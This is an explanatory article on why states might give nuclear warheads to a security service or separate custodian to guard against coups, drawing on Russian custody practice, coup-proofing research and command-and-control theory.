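# Security-service custody of nuclear warheads as protection against coups

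## Warheads, missiles and the people who hold them

Under security-service custody, a state leaves its nuclear warheads with a secret police, a ruler's guard or a similar body instead of the soldiers who would fire them. The usual explanation is that a ruler who fears his own officers wants to ensure that a plotter who wins over a missile unit does not also get warheads. Many accounts treat the Soviet Union as the model case, with its secret police, the KGB, as custodian in the early Cold War, but how much the KGB controlled is disputed. Some other nuclear states leave warheads with a special branch of the army, and some have used civilians. In China, the depots answer to the Communist Party's military commission.

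A state can make such a choice only because the parts of a nuclear weapon can be separated. The warhead is the part that explodes. The US Department of Defense's *The Nuclear Weapons Handbook 2020 [Revised]* (2020) calls the missile that carries it to its target the "delivery vehicle" and the submarine or bomber that launches the missile the "delivery platform"; "delivery system" covers both. Using the weapon also requires an order and, if it has locks, the codes that unlock them. Different people can control the warhead, the delivery vehicle, the codes and the order.

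Most of the world's warheads are kept apart from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them, so on an ordinary day someone other than a missile crew or a pilot holds them. The nine nuclear-armed states had about 9,745 warheads in their military stockpiles in January 2026, of which some 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft. The rest were in central storage. These estimates come from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and appear in Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*.

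### From the store to the launcher in Russia

Custody here means physical possession of a weapon, which includes storing it, guarding it, and being able to hand it over or refuse to. The US Department of Defense defines the word more administratively, as responsibility for controlling and moving nuclear weapons and for access to them. An official can hold that responsibility from far away. Physical possession is the more useful test in a coup, because control of the weapons then depends on which troops are guarding them.

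In Russia those troops belong to the 12th Main Directorate of the defence ministry. The directorate receives warheads from the assembly plant, stores and services them, and delivers them to the units that operate the missiles, aircraft and submarines, which make up the delivery force. *Lock them Up* (Podvig and Serrat, 2017), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes this system, drawing partly on a semi-official history of the directorate. It counts twelve large national stores and 34 smaller ones, many of them attached to particular bases. By its account, another body takes custody only when the weapon is on a delivery system that goes on combat duty.

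The Iskander-M is a short-range missile that the Russian army fires from trucks. In peacetime, each of its warheads sits in its own container in a national store, which may be far from the missile brigade. The store that supplies Kaliningrad, Russia's exclave on the Baltic, is more than 1,000 kilometres away. If relations with an enemy worsen and Russia enters what its planners call a "threatening period", the directorate can move the warhead forward to a smaller store in the region. In an acute crisis, the directorate can take the warhead directly to the brigade.

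After an order to raise readiness, directorate troops load the container onto a special truck and drive it to a meeting point, normally some distance from the missile base. There they take the warhead out and fit it to the missile, and the missile goes onto its launcher. From then on the brigade has a working nuclear weapon. Fitting a warhead to its missile, or loading a nuclear weapon on an aircraft, is called mating. The directorate's troops can probably keep warheads in the field for days or even weeks, but unused ones must eventually go back for maintenance and protection that only a proper store provides. Warheads are most vulnerable to theft in transport, while the stores are very hard to enter, according to FAS's *12th Main Directorate*, a profile from 2000.

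The directorate keeps custody of weapons carried by aircraft for longer. Gravity bombs are stored fully assembled in their containers. The warheads of air-launched cruise missiles are stored separately from the missiles and may be several kilometres from the runway, so directorate troops bring them to the airfield, fit them, and take the finished weapon out to the aircraft. They hand a weapon over to the crew only when it is on an aircraft that is ready to take off. The commander of a Russian bomber base therefore always has aircraft, pilots and missiles under his command, but has nuclear weapons for perhaps only the last few minutes before a mission leaves.

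Exercises in May 2026 rehearsed parts of this sequence, though the official description differs from the older one in some details. *Russian military practices raising nuclear-capable units to highest combat readiness* (Teslova, 2026) reports a defence ministry statement that munitions went to field storage points, and that missile unit personnel then practised receiving the warheads, "equipping carrier missiles with the munitions" and moving in secret to launch positions. *Russia continues nuclear-capable weapons drills involving strategic missile forces, fleets* (Teslova, 2026) reports that a day later the ministry described air units loading warheads onto air-launched Kinzhal missiles. If these statements are literally accurate, missile troops and airmen attached the warheads themselves, and the handover came one step earlier than Podvig and Serrat describe. But the ministry may simply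 have combined the work of two units in a press release about a drill with 64,000 participants, so the statements are weak evidence that the procedure has changed.

Long-range missiles are the main exception to this arrangement. When a new intercontinental missile goes into its silo or onto its mobile launcher, a directorate crew installs the warheads and then hands the armed missile over to the Strategic Rocket Forces. Submarine missiles get their warheads before they go into the submarine. The directorate's people return for regular checks, and probably take the warheads to the local store when a missile is down for maintenance, but otherwise the warheads stay with the people who would launch them. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), an annual estimate by researchers at the Federation of American Scientists, judges that these missiles can be launched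 within minutes.

The researchers estimate that Russia had about 4,400 warheads in March 2026, with about 892 on land-based long-range missiles and 704 on submarine missiles. The directorate would normally hold the other 2,800 or so: some 200 at bomber bases, 810 long-range warheads in reserve, and 1,794 for shorter-range systems. The researchers have little confidence in the last figure. Separate custody keeps nearly two thirds of the arsenal away from the delivery force, but the rest includes every weapon on high alert. Anyone who argues that separate custody protects the Kremlin from its own soldiers has to account for the roughly 1,600 warheads those soldiers already have.

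Podvig and Serrat note that most of the units running the smaller stores at operational bases belonged to the services, such as the Air Force or the Rocket Forces, until 2009, when they came under the directorate. Before then, the people who kept the warheads at many bases had the same commander as the people who would use them.

In Scripps News' *This Russian Force Stands Between Putin And A Nuclear Strike*, Podvig said that the keepers were nicknamed "deaf and dumb" in Soviet days, that they tend to spend their whole careers at one site, and that their culture is professional and not very ideological. Bill Moon, a former American official who worked with them on securing Russian storage sites, described them similarly and could not say whether the directorate's head would ever question an order. These are outsiders' impressions of a secretive force. If they are right, the directorate would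 be a reliable obstacle to a colonel who turned up without proper orders, but much less of one to a plotter who controlled the people who issue the orders.

### Possession, permission and locks

Use authority is the recognised right to order a weapon used, and a person can hold it in full without custody of any weapon. Kristensen and colleagues report that only President Putin, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff are thought to have the briefcases through which an order would go. They also report that either the minister or the chief must sign an order from Putin, but this claim rests on a single earlier work and outsiders cannot check it. None of the three stores or guards warheads. The head of the 12th Main Directorate has thousands of warheads in his bunkers but no right to order the use of one. A missile crew on alert has a mated weapon and the means to launch it,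 but no right to fire until the order comes.

Use control means the codes, devices and procedures that stop a weapon from working without authorisation. The American handbook defines their purpose as to "prevent or delay" unauthorised use, so they may not stop it indefinitely. One such device is the permissive action link, a coded lock in or on the warhead. The two-person rule needs no machinery, only that at least two authorised people, each able to spot a wrong step by the other, keep sensitive material under constant watch. Custody and use control can be in different hands, so a unit that steals a locked warhead may be unable to set it off, and an official who has only the code cannot set it off either.

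Fitting a warhead to a missile does not by itself transfer custody. On a Russian airfield, the directorate keeps custody of a cruise missile with its warhead fitted until the missile is on an aircraft ready to leave. Warheads can also be held in custody without a delivery force nearby. When Podvig and Serrat wrote, the United States had bombs at Incirlik in Turkey but no fighter wing there, and Turkish pilots were reportedly no longer certified for nuclear missions, so aircraft would have had to fly in from elsewhere to collect the bombs.

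The separation is clearest where custodian and pilot serve different countries. According to SIPRI, Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey host American B61 bombs and fly aircraft that can carry them. Podvig and Serrat found that in the first four countries, American squadrons of about 110 people look after the bombs at the bases where the host country's aircraft would carry them. The allied unit cannot use a bomb without two orders. One goes through NATO commanders to the unit and gives it the mission. The other goes down the American chain of command and tells the custodians to release the weapon.

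Russia has a similar arrangement with Belarus, which now has Iskander launchers and aircraft that can carry Russian warheads. The May 2026 exercises included mock deliveries of warheads to Belarusian missile units, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *In The Latest Russia-Belarus Non-Strategic Nuclear Exercise, Putin and Lukashenka Show Teeth* (2026). President Lukashenko has said that "dozens" of warheads are already in Belarus. Kristensen and colleagues found no conclusive public evidence of that as of March 2026, though a storage depot near Asipovichy was almost finished. The new housing beside it would probably go to staff of the 12th Main Directorate. If warheads arrive, Russian troops will hold them and the Belarusian brigade will have only the launchers.

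### Coups, security services and kinds of autocracy

A coup is an illegal attempt by people inside the state, usually soldiers, to seize executive power, as when a general sends tanks to the presidential palace. Popular uprisings and foreign invasions are not coups, although either may give a general the opportunity to attempt one.

A security service is a state body for internal security, intelligence or the protection of the ruler that stands outside the regular army's command. Its members may wear uniforms, live in barracks and drive armoured vehicles, since the definition depends on the chain of command. Russia today has separate custody but not security-service custody, because the 12th Main Directorate is made up of soldiers who report to the same defence ministry as the missile crews. The two chains of command are mostly separate but meet at the top of that ministry, so the arrangement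 does little to protect against a disloyal defence minister.

Autocracies differ in who controls appointments and policy. In a personalist regime, one ruler does. In a party regime, the ruling party does, through an organisation that can outlive any single leader. In a military regime, a group of officers does. Real governments often mix these types. North Korea has both a ruling party and a ruling family, and few would say the party is in charge. The type of regime matters for warhead custody because it affects whom the leadership fears. A personalist ruler has to worry about anyone with armed men, including the head of his own bodyguard. A party leadership has to worry about generals who put themselves above the party, and a junta mostly about fellow officers.

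### Kinds of custodian

Security-service custody means custody by the secret police, and most of the argument about it rests on the case of the Soviet KGB. The police would have their own commanders and informers, and good reason to distrust the army. Party control of a depot is different, because the people inside it can be ordinary soldiers. In China, the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces, oversees both the warhead stores and the missile brigades, and the party leadership keeps the two separate within its own army.

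Russia now keeps its warheads in the custody of a dedicated army division, and Pakistan does the same in a different form. Soldiers then guard warheads from other soldiers, so a ruler who distrusts the whole officer corps gains little. Civilian agencies have also held nuclear weapons. In the late 1940s a civilian commission had custody of American bombs. The US Department of Defense now holds a nuclear weapon for most of its life, while a civilian agency designs, builds and dismantles it.

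The last kind is the regime guard, an armed force that exists to protect the ruler or the ruling order. The examples are Saddam Hussein's Iraq and the Islamic Republic of Iran. Neither is among the nine nuclear-armed states, so the evidence concerns missiles and other strategic weapons. Iran's Revolutionary Guard, for instance, operates ballistic missiles. If such a force also received warheads, the same people would control both the warheads and the means of delivering them, and the ruler's protection would depend entirely on their loyalty.

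## Why a ruler might keep warheads from his own soldiers

The usual explanation for security-service custody is coup-proofing, meaning the measures a ruler takes to make soldiers less likely to attempt a coup or succeed in one. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999), a study of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, applies the term to anything a regime does to prevent a military coup. *Coup-Proofing and Civil War* (Sudduth 2016), a review of later research, uses it only for measures that reduce the army's ability to seize power, which excludes higher pay and other favours that reduce its desire to do so.

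Counterbalancing protects a ruler from coups by setting up armed bodies outside the regular army's command to check it, such as a presidential guard or an armed secret police. A purge removes officers whom the ruler distrusts but creates no rival to the army. Rotation moves commanders to new posts before their troops grow attached to them. Surveillance uncovers plots early enough for the ruler to arrest the plotters. Bribery gives officers a reason to stay loyal, but Jonathan Powell argues in *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012) that the resources that keep an army content also make it more capable.

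Separate custody counts as counterbalancing only if the custodian is outside the army's command, as a secret police is and Russia's 12th Main Directorate is not. Even then, the custodian differs from a presidential guard because its job is to keep warheads from mutinous troops, not to fight them. A closer parallel is a Saudi practice that Quinlivan mentions. The air force keeps its aircraft but commonly gets limited fuel for training flights, so its pilots cannot fly far.

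### Whether counterweights work

Quinlivan counted 55 coup attempts in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, about half of them successful. Syria alone had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad took power in Syria in 1970, and Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq in 1979. Both were still in office when Quinlivan wrote, and he credited their survival to five measures that their regimes shared with the Saudi monarchy. All three regimes gave sensitive posts to relatives and members of trusted tribes or sects, built a second army, set several security agencies to watch the soldiers and each other, improved the technical skills of regular officers, and funded all of this.

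Quinlivan argues that training officers well helps protect against coups because skilled officers can judge how many units they would need to beat the second army. They then have to recruit more plotters, which makes the security agencies more likely to find out.

His evidence comes from three regimes that survived, so it cannot show how often rulers elsewhere took the same precautions and fell anyway. Erica De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) uses a wider range of evidence, combining data on security forces in many countries with sixteen case studies. She found that coup attempts against rulers with counterweights are less likely to succeed but no less likely to happen. The odds of an attempt rise in the year after a ruler creates a new security force. Her later dataset (De Bruin 2021) covers 375 security forces in 110 countries between 1960 and 2010.

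De Bruin's book separates the results for new security forces by type, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*. New militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. De Bruin could not rule out reverse causation, since a ruler who expects a coup has more reason to create a new force.

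Other researchers get different results, partly because they measure counterbalancing differently. Sudduth reports that Powell found fewer coup attempts and fewer successful coups where paramilitary forces were large relative to the army, but no effect from the number of rival military organisations. Tobias Böhmelt and Ulrich Pilster found the fewest attempts at a moderate level of counterbalancing and no effect on success, which conflicts with De Bruin's main finding. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, disputes Quinlivan's conclusion about the region he studied. Coups became rarer there and rulers lasted longer, but the risk that a coup would eventually bring a ruler down stayed high.

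None of these researchers studied who held nuclear weapons, so their results apply to warhead custody only by analogy. If the analogy holds, a separate custodian would do more to help defeat a coup than to prevent one. Taking warheads away from soldiers who already have them is also risky, because creating a new rival to the army may provoke a coup. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) concerns the same danger of military retaliation and links a dictator's success to his timing. A ruler who gives his country's first warheads to a body outside the army may avoid this danger, since the army loses nothing it already had.

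### The case for separate custody

The argument for separate custody as coup-proofing rests on five claims:

1. Soldiers are the people most likely to attempt a coup.
2. A warhead would help them.
3. A custodian outside the army would refuse to give them one.
4. The custodian would not attempt a coup itself.
5. The ruler can live with nuclear forces that take longer to get ready.

If any of these is false, the arrangement protects him much less than it appears to.

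Soldiers are the most obvious coup threat because they have most of the weapons and are trained to use them together. Albrecht and Eibl (2018), using data on who led coups in the Middle East and North Africa, found that the best way to prevent a coup depends on whether the plotters are elite officers or lower-ranking combat officers. This distinction matters for warheads too, because a separate custodian hinders a colonel more than a chief of staff.

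### What a plotter could do with a warhead

Firing the weapon would rarely make sense for a coup plotter. The people he needs to defeat are usually in the capital, along with the ministries he wants to run and the officers he wants to win over, so a nuclear explosion there would destroy what he is trying to seize. Troops loyal to the government and approaching through open country would be a more plausible target, but he would be killing his own country's soldiers while other officers were still deciding whom to support. He would also need a working missile or aircraft, a willing crew and any codes the weapon requires.

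Making a threat is easier and might work for someone who mainly wants to be left alone. Around December 1966, during China's Cultural Revolution, the party boss of the Xinjiang region reportedly made an indirect threat to seize the country's nuclear test site, according to *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais 2013). A regional chief might hold off his enemies that way for some time. A nuclear threat seems less likely to make a president resign, because the president can doubt that the plotter would destroy the city he hopes to govern.

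Warheads might also help plotters deal with foreign governments. Other governments have strong reasons to talk to whoever controls a nuclear arsenal, and a plotter might hope that this would lead to early recognition. But those governments might just as easily refuse to recognise a general who had stolen the weapons. Warheads are more likely to help by deterring intervention, because a foreign power thinking of sending troops to rescue the ousted ruler would have to consider whether the plotters could use even one warhead. This matters only where an ally or neighbour would otherwise step in, and perhaps only for a few days, since a plotter who wins gets the whole arsenal anyway.

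Most research on coups suggests that a warhead would be nearly useless in those few days. Edward Luttwak, whose 1969 handbook on coups Quinlivan discusses, described a coup as the infiltration of a small but critical part of the state, which the plotters then use to cut the government off from the rest. They need to move quickly and get the remaining officials and the population to accept the result. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* analyses coups as coordination games, in which each officer's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do, so an officer who wants to end up on the winning side will join whoever seems to be winning. Plotters can look like winners by holding the capital and announcing that they are in charge, and having a warhead in a distant depot would do little to strengthen that impression.

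In the case studies, De Bruin puts more weight on another obstacle to coups, the threat of armed resistance from forces that expect to lose out under a new regime. A nuclear weapon is not much help against these forces either, because plotters can't use one to clear a presidential guard out of a palace.

A warhead could still matter as a symbol under the coordination account. News that the plotters had nuclear weapons might persuade hesitant officers that the coup had already succeeded, much as the capture of a state broadcaster might. Denying plotters this advantage would help a ruler only modestly, and the claim that a warhead would help a plotter is the weakest of the five. But a ruler may keep warheads from his soldiers because he fears a general with a bomb, even if the general would have little use for it.

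### Trusting the custodian

De Bruin's work gives some reason to expect a custodian to refuse to hand warheads to coup plotters. Guards, secret police and other security forces develop their own interests over time, and they can expect a government installed by the army to demote or disband them. Refusal also demands less of warhead guards, who mostly have to keep the doors shut, than of a presidential guard. Quinlivan observes that an army endangers a regime by acting, whereas a security service can let it fall by failing to act.

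Security-service guards may have to do more than refuse to hand over warheads if the plotters send troops. Quinlivan sets several conditions for a second army that can protect a ruler. It should report to him outside the defence ministry, carry the same kinds of weapons as regular units and believe that it can fight them. It must also be near key places, above all the capital. A few hundred guards at a remote depot could meet the first condition but fail the others. If the nearest army garrison is large and disloyal, their refusal might delay the plotters for only a few hours, though a coup can be over in that time.

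The custodian's loyalty is more doubtful. In June 1973, Nazim Kzar, the security chief of Iraq's ruling Baath Party, nearly succeeded in a coup that was badly organised and had little political support. He was the regime's only security chief, and Iraq multiplied its security agencies afterwards. In early 1984, after a serious illness, President Asad of Syria suspected that his brother Rifaat wanted to succeed him. Rifaat commanded the Defense Companies, which Asad had created to protect the regime and whose four brigades were the largest force in Damascus. Asad brought other special units into the capital, and Rifaat backed down after a stand-off of about a month. In Moscow in August 1991, the head of the KGB was one of the coup plotters.

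These cases show a tension in the argument for separate custody. If a warhead would help a plotter in the army, it would also help a secret-police chief who had hundreds of them, and if it would not, the ruler gains little by keeping it from the army. The tension is resolved if a warhead is dangerous only together with a missile or aircraft, because then neither the police nor the army can use one alone. That works as long as the police have no means of delivery and the two do not conspire. Even then, a custodian could refuse to release weapons when the ruler wants them, or threaten to set one off where it is, if he is able to.

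Keeping warheads from soldiers also reduces readiness, as the next section discusses. Rulers have accepted serious military disadvantages from other kinds of coup-proofing. Sudduth cites Caitlin Talmadge, among others, on Iraq's poor performance against Iran and in the Gulf War. Saddam promoted officers for loyalty, restricted training and communication among commanders, and used his intelligence services against his own forces. Pilster and Böhmelt found that in wars between 1965 and 1999, the more coup-proofing an attacker had done relative to the defender, the more soldiers it lost for each enemy soldier killed.

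Quinlivan is less negative about the special units, which often have better weapons and longer-serving soldiers. He sees the damage as coming when they have to fight alongside the regular army, or when the ruler holds them back. In the 1973 war with Israel, Syria kept its newest tanks with divisions near the rear and sent other divisions to make the first assault.

Separate custody causes delay, while promoting officers for loyalty makes an army less competent, so we can infer little from these findings about how much delay a ruler would accept. Using worldwide data from 1970 to 2001, Brown, Fariss and McMahon (2015) found support for the idea that leaders who have coup-proofed their armies seek chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and alliances, to make up for the weakness. Such a ruler depends on these weapons more than most rulers do, but he also has more reason to keep them from his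 soldiers.

### Other reasons to keep warheads apart

A state may store warheads away from its missile crews for reasons unrelated to coups. Warheads need specialist maintenance, and people who handle them every day are less likely to cause an accident. Warheads also need protection from thieves and terrorists. Sokolski and Tertrais recount that in 1960 a committee of the US Congress found that a single 18-year-old sentry with a carbine was all that protected American weapons in Europe from theft or misuse. That finding led to coded locks. So a government can worry about theft and unauthorised use without expecting its own army to overthrow it.

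Secrecy and bureaucratic habit could explain why the secret police in particular held warheads. If they guarded the laboratories that built the bomb, letting them keep the finished weapons meant that fewer outsiders learned about the bombs. Agencies also tend to keep what they build, and a civilian commission held the first American bombs even though the United States had no serious fear of a coup. Slow technology may be another reason, because before locks were available, keeping a weapon's parts separate was one of the few physical ways to prevent unauthorised use. Combination locks appeared on American warheads only in the late 1950s, and about half the American arsenal in Europe still had old four-digit ones in the early 1980s.

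Secret police custody of a country's first bombs is equally consistent with several of these explanations, so it is little evidence that the ruler feared a coup. The chain of command is more informative. A ruler who fears his generals would want the custodian to report to him without going through the defence ministry. If his concern were safety or theft, a well-trained branch of the army would do. Leaving warheads with the agency that made them suggests habit, but habit would be a poor explanation for an order transferring them from soldiers to police.

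Timing can also distinguish the explanations. If fear of coups is the motive, custody should tighten after a plot or a quarrel with the generals and loosen once the ruler feels secure. It should also continue after reliable locks become available, since locks would remove much of the reason for separation if technology were the only problem. Sudduth describes a useful comparison by Stephen Biddle and Robert Zirkle, though it was not about nuclear weapons. They found that Saddam, who feared a coup, purged and rotated his officers, while leaders in North Vietnam, who had little such fear, relaxed political control of theirs. A comparable study of warheads would look at nuclear states with similar technology and different levels of coup risk, but there are so few nuclear states that any pattern would be weak evidence.

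Documents that state the motive would be better still, but they are rare. Sokolski warns that it is hard to establish what people intended in past nuclear crises, because those involved may now have reasons to embellish or lie. Records from the time, such as an order transferring warheads from one body to another, are therefore better evidence than a general's memoirs.

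## Always usable, never misused: the price of separate custody

Soldiers who have to fetch their warheads from another organisation need more time to fire them, and an enemy may not give them that time. Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, named the wider problem the always/never dilemma. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) explains that nuclear weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never without a legal order. Most measures that serve one of these goals hinder the other.

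For the weapons to be always usable, the warheads, the delivery force and the communications with the leadership must survive an enemy attack. An enemy can destroy the weapons, which strategists call pre-emption. It can also kill the leaders or cut their communications so that nobody can order a reply, which they call decapitation. "Never misused" means preventing accidents and unauthorised use. In *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, Giles David Arceneaux's definition of unauthorised use includes an officer who deliberately bypasses the chain of command and one who fires without asking because the enemy is about to overrun his position.

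A ruler who fears a coup wants to keep warheads out of plotters' hands even if the plotters would not set one off, which is stricter than the "never" requirement that no warhead be detonated without authorization.

### Tight control and delegation

Feaver distinguished assertive command of nuclear forces, in which political leaders keep both the decisions and the weapons under close central control, from delegative command, in which they give field officers possession of the weapons and some freedom to decide. Security-service custody is an assertive measure. Assertive command makes accidents and unauthorised use less likely but slows the response, and delegative command does the reverse.

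Feaver's *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* (winter 1992–93) applied the contrast to newer nuclear states. He reasoned from general principles because reliable data were scarce. He expected leaders to delegate if they trusted their officers and to keep tight control if they feared them. He also expected more delegation where leaders thought their weapons had to be ready quickly, as they might in a small country with few warheads and a nuclear-armed enemy.

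A ruler who fears a coup wants as many obstacles as possible between his officers and a working weapon, but each obstacle also gives an enemy launching a surprise attack a way to keep the weapons from being used. The enemy can bomb the depot, block the road from it or cut the line that would carry the release order. Crews that already have their weapons and instructions are much harder to stop, because the enemy has to find every launcher.

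The conflict between keeping warheads usable and preventing their misuse is worst when orders from the capital stop. *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (Narang, 2019), a paper on nuclear command, control and communications, uses "fails safe" for a force that nobody can use when this happens and "fails deadly" for one that its crews can still use. Warheads in a separate depot fail safe, because the guards keep the doors shut until someone they recognise tells them to open. The ruler wants the doors kept shut if plotters have cut his telephone lines, but opened if an enemy missile has hit his bunker, and the guards may not know which has happened.

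### When the warheads change hands

Soldiers have to deliver the weapons, so every state that intends to use them must eventually hand them to the military. Narang and Arceneaux both argue that the useful question is when. Arceneaux calls control delegative if commanders are able to use the weapons even in peacetime, conditional if leaders give them that ability early in a crisis, and assertive if leaders wait until late in a crisis. His categories cover only the ability to use the weapons. Leaders may keep the authority to use them throughout.

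Separate custody protects a ruler from a coup only until the warheads are handed to the military. Under conditional control, this happens when troops are mobilising and everyone is uncertain about what will happen next, so an officer planning a coup could wait for a crisis. An enemy that sees warheads going onto missiles may also conclude that an attack is coming and strike first. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, judges assertive control the least dangerous in a crisis, but a state that adopts it may be unable to respond to a first strike.

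He classes Russia as conditional, partly because, he says, it keeps warheads off its ballistic missiles in peacetime. It does so with the Iskander but not with its long-range missiles on land and in submarines. A state can follow different patterns for different weapons, so a single label may obscure which part of the arsenal a plotter could reach most easily.

### Arceneaux's theory

Arceneaux tries to explain why nuclear states other than the United States and the Soviet Union chose different kinds of control. He uses three variables, in a fixed order.

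The first factor is whether the state has a nearby enemy with much stronger conventional forces that could invade quickly. Mountains or a wide stretch of water can rule out a quick invasion. Such an enemy pushes leaders towards delegating control of nuclear weapons, because even a limited invasion becomes riskier if local commanders can respond with them.

Domestic threats to the regime, such as coups, armed rebellions and mass protests, push leaders towards central control. Leaders want to deny their rivals resources and independence, keep the political prestige of the weapons for themselves, and protect the arsenal from people who threaten both it and the regime. Arceneaux predicts delegative control where there is only a foreign threat of this kind, assertive control where there is only a domestic threat, and conditional control where there are both.

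Military autonomy matters only if neither threat is present. It means the armed forces' freedom to choose their own senior commanders, plan their own operations and influence policy. Arceneaux expects officers to prefer delegation, so he predicts that autonomous forces will get it and closely supervised ones will not. He measures autonomy by how the government treats the conventional forces, because using nuclear arrangements to explain nuclear arrangements would be circular.

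The foreign threat in this theory is a conventional invasion, not a surprise nuclear strike. Arceneaux tested vulnerability to a nuclear strike as a rival explanation and found that it explained the cases poorly. India kept tight control although two nuclear-armed neighbours could hit it quickly. Britain delegated before its leaders feared that a Soviet strike could destroy their bombers, and continued to do so after the Soviet Union collapsed. These governments do not seem to have acted consistently on the fear of surprise attack, though it is a good reason to delegate.

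### India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom

Arceneaux tests the theory on one country with each kind of control. India is his example of assertive control. Mountains protect it from China, its conventional forces are stronger than Pakistan's, and its army has never threatened the political order. The remaining factor in the theory is military autonomy, which is low in India. Civilian leaders abolished the post of commander-in-chief soon after independence and kept officers out of nuclear planning for decades. The prime minister's office must approve each step in readying a weapon.

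Retired admiral Arun Prakash told Arceneaux that Indian politicians feared that access to nuclear weapons would give the armed forces too much power at home. That is close to a fear of coups, yet Arceneaux codes India as having no serious domestic threat. India's low military autonomy may itself be a form of coup-proofing that worked. If so, the second and third variables are not as separate as the theory requires.

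Pakistan faces threats of both foreign attack and coups. India defeated it in 1971 and has much larger forces close to Pakistan's main cities, and Pakistan's own army has taken over the government four times. As the theory predicts, control of the warheads is conditional. Pakistan stores them partly disassembled and away from their missiles in peacetime, but it can assemble them quickly and give them to field commanders early in a crisis.

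Pakistan is a problematic example because the army runs the arsenal. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, the civilian leader, put a close friend in charge of the atomic energy commission in 1972 to keep the programme under political control. General Zia ul-Haq overthrew him in 1977, and the army took over the programme. Pakistan had no usable weapon then, so the episode cannot show how warhead guards would have behaved, but political control did not protect Bhutto. Central control in Pakistan now protects the army's leadership from terrorists, insiders and civilian rivals, but it does not protect a civilian leader from the army.

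Britain is the delegative case. The English Channel and NATO's forces on the continent separated it from the Soviet army, its political system was stable, and its officers had considerable autonomy. A committee of senior officers planned how the armed forces would manage the first British bombs, and the air force got custody of all the parts. Britain's missile submarines now carry everything needed to launch, with no coded locks. Each prime minister writes a letter of instructions for submarine commanders to open if they lose contact with the government.

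By Arceneaux's count, the theory gets nine of ten cases right. That is a good record but not a severe test, because analysts already knew roughly what most of these states did, and the count depends on judging whether each threat was serious enough to include. *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (Arceneaux 2015) gave civil-military relations much more weight. In it, he noted that India and Pakistan were the reverse of what Feaver's reasoning implied, since India had the obedient army but kept tighter control. An army strong enough to overthrow the government may also be strong enough to insist on having the weapons.

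None of the three countries gave its warheads to a secret police force. The cases support the claim that rulers under domestic threat centralise control in peacetime, but they provide little evidence about whether a security service is a good custodian.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how adding a custodian affects both the risk that a valid order fails and the risk that a plot succeeds. Suppose that a weapon can be used only if every custodian agrees. Each custodian has a 2% chance of failing to act on a valid order, through error, breakdown or refusal, and a 10% chance of joining a plot if there is one. These probabilities are made up, and the calculation at first treats the custodians as independent of each other.

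With *n* custodians, the chance that the weapon fails when the ruler wants it is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, and the chance that plotters can misuse it is 0.1ⁿ.

| Arrangement | Fails when wanted | Open to misuse |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 2% | 10% |
| Two, both needed | 4.0% | 1% |
| Three, all needed | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| Two, with a 5% chance of joint recruitment | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| Three, with a 5% chance of joint recruitment | 5.9% | 5.1% |
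| Two, either of whom can act alone | 0.04% | 19% |

A second custodian is worth adding, since it cuts the risk of misuse by nine percentage points and raises the risk of failure by about two. A third cuts the risk of misuse by only another 0.9 points and raises the risk of failure by 1.9. If a plot and a war are equally likely, a third custodian makes sense only for a ruler who thinks misuse is more than twice as bad as failure.

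Plotters might also recruit both custodians together, perhaps because both owe their careers to the same minister or blame the ruler for the same lost war. If the chance of this is 5%, and the custodians otherwise decide separately as before, the risk of misuse rises from 1% to about 6% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01). Adding a third custodian who would join the same joint plot lowers the risk only to 5.1%, but adding one whom the joint plot could not reach lowers it to 0.6%. The weapon would be equally likely to fail when wanted in both cases, so independence matters more than the number of custodians.

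For a ruler worried about a coup, the number of guards matters less than who appoints them, who pays them and whom they would have to betray. Lewis and Tertrais describe an arrangement that sends separate orders for launchers and warheads down two chains of command. This adds little protection if both chains report to the same minister, as they do in Russia.

The last row of the table shows the opposite choice, in which either of two custodians can act alone. The weapon then almost never fails, but plotters need to win over only one custodian.

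The calculation ignores delay, so a custodian who obeys the order but delivers the warhead a day late counts as a success, though the war may be over by then. It also ignores enemy attack on the depots, which could make every warhead inside unusable however loyal the guards are. Real custodians also bargain. A police chief who can withhold warheads can ask for a bigger budget or a say in the succession, and his loyalty may depend on whether he gets it. Rival services that never talk to each other are less likely to plot together, but they may also be slower to mate a warhead to its missile. On the other hand, Quinlivan's point that wider plots are easier to detect applies here too, so the calculation probably understates how much a second custodian deters a plot.

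### Why the dilemma is sharper for autocrats

A British prime minister can put nuclear weapons on a submarine without worrying that the crew will use them to take over the government. Many autocrats can't trust their officers that far, so keeping weapons ready to use is riskier for them. They may also need that readiness more if, as Brown, Fariss and McMahon's work suggests, they rely on nuclear weapons to make up for armies weakened by coup-proofing. In Arceneaux's terms, a weak army makes a stronger neighbour more dangerous, which is a reason to delegate control of the weapons, but the distrust that weakened the army also discourages delegation.

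Succession makes this worse in personalist regimes. India has a designated successor who can authorise nuclear use if the prime minister dies, and British prime ministers leave sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government is destroyed. Both arrangements reduce the danger that an enemy could disable the arsenal by killing the leader. In a personalist regime, naming a deputy with nuclear authority gives that person a reason to want the ruler gone, and Asad's stand-off with his brother shows how quickly a relative can become a rival. If the ruler names no one, an enemy may think that killing him would paralyse the whole arsenal. North Korea's provision for automatic strikes is one attempt to avoid this choice.

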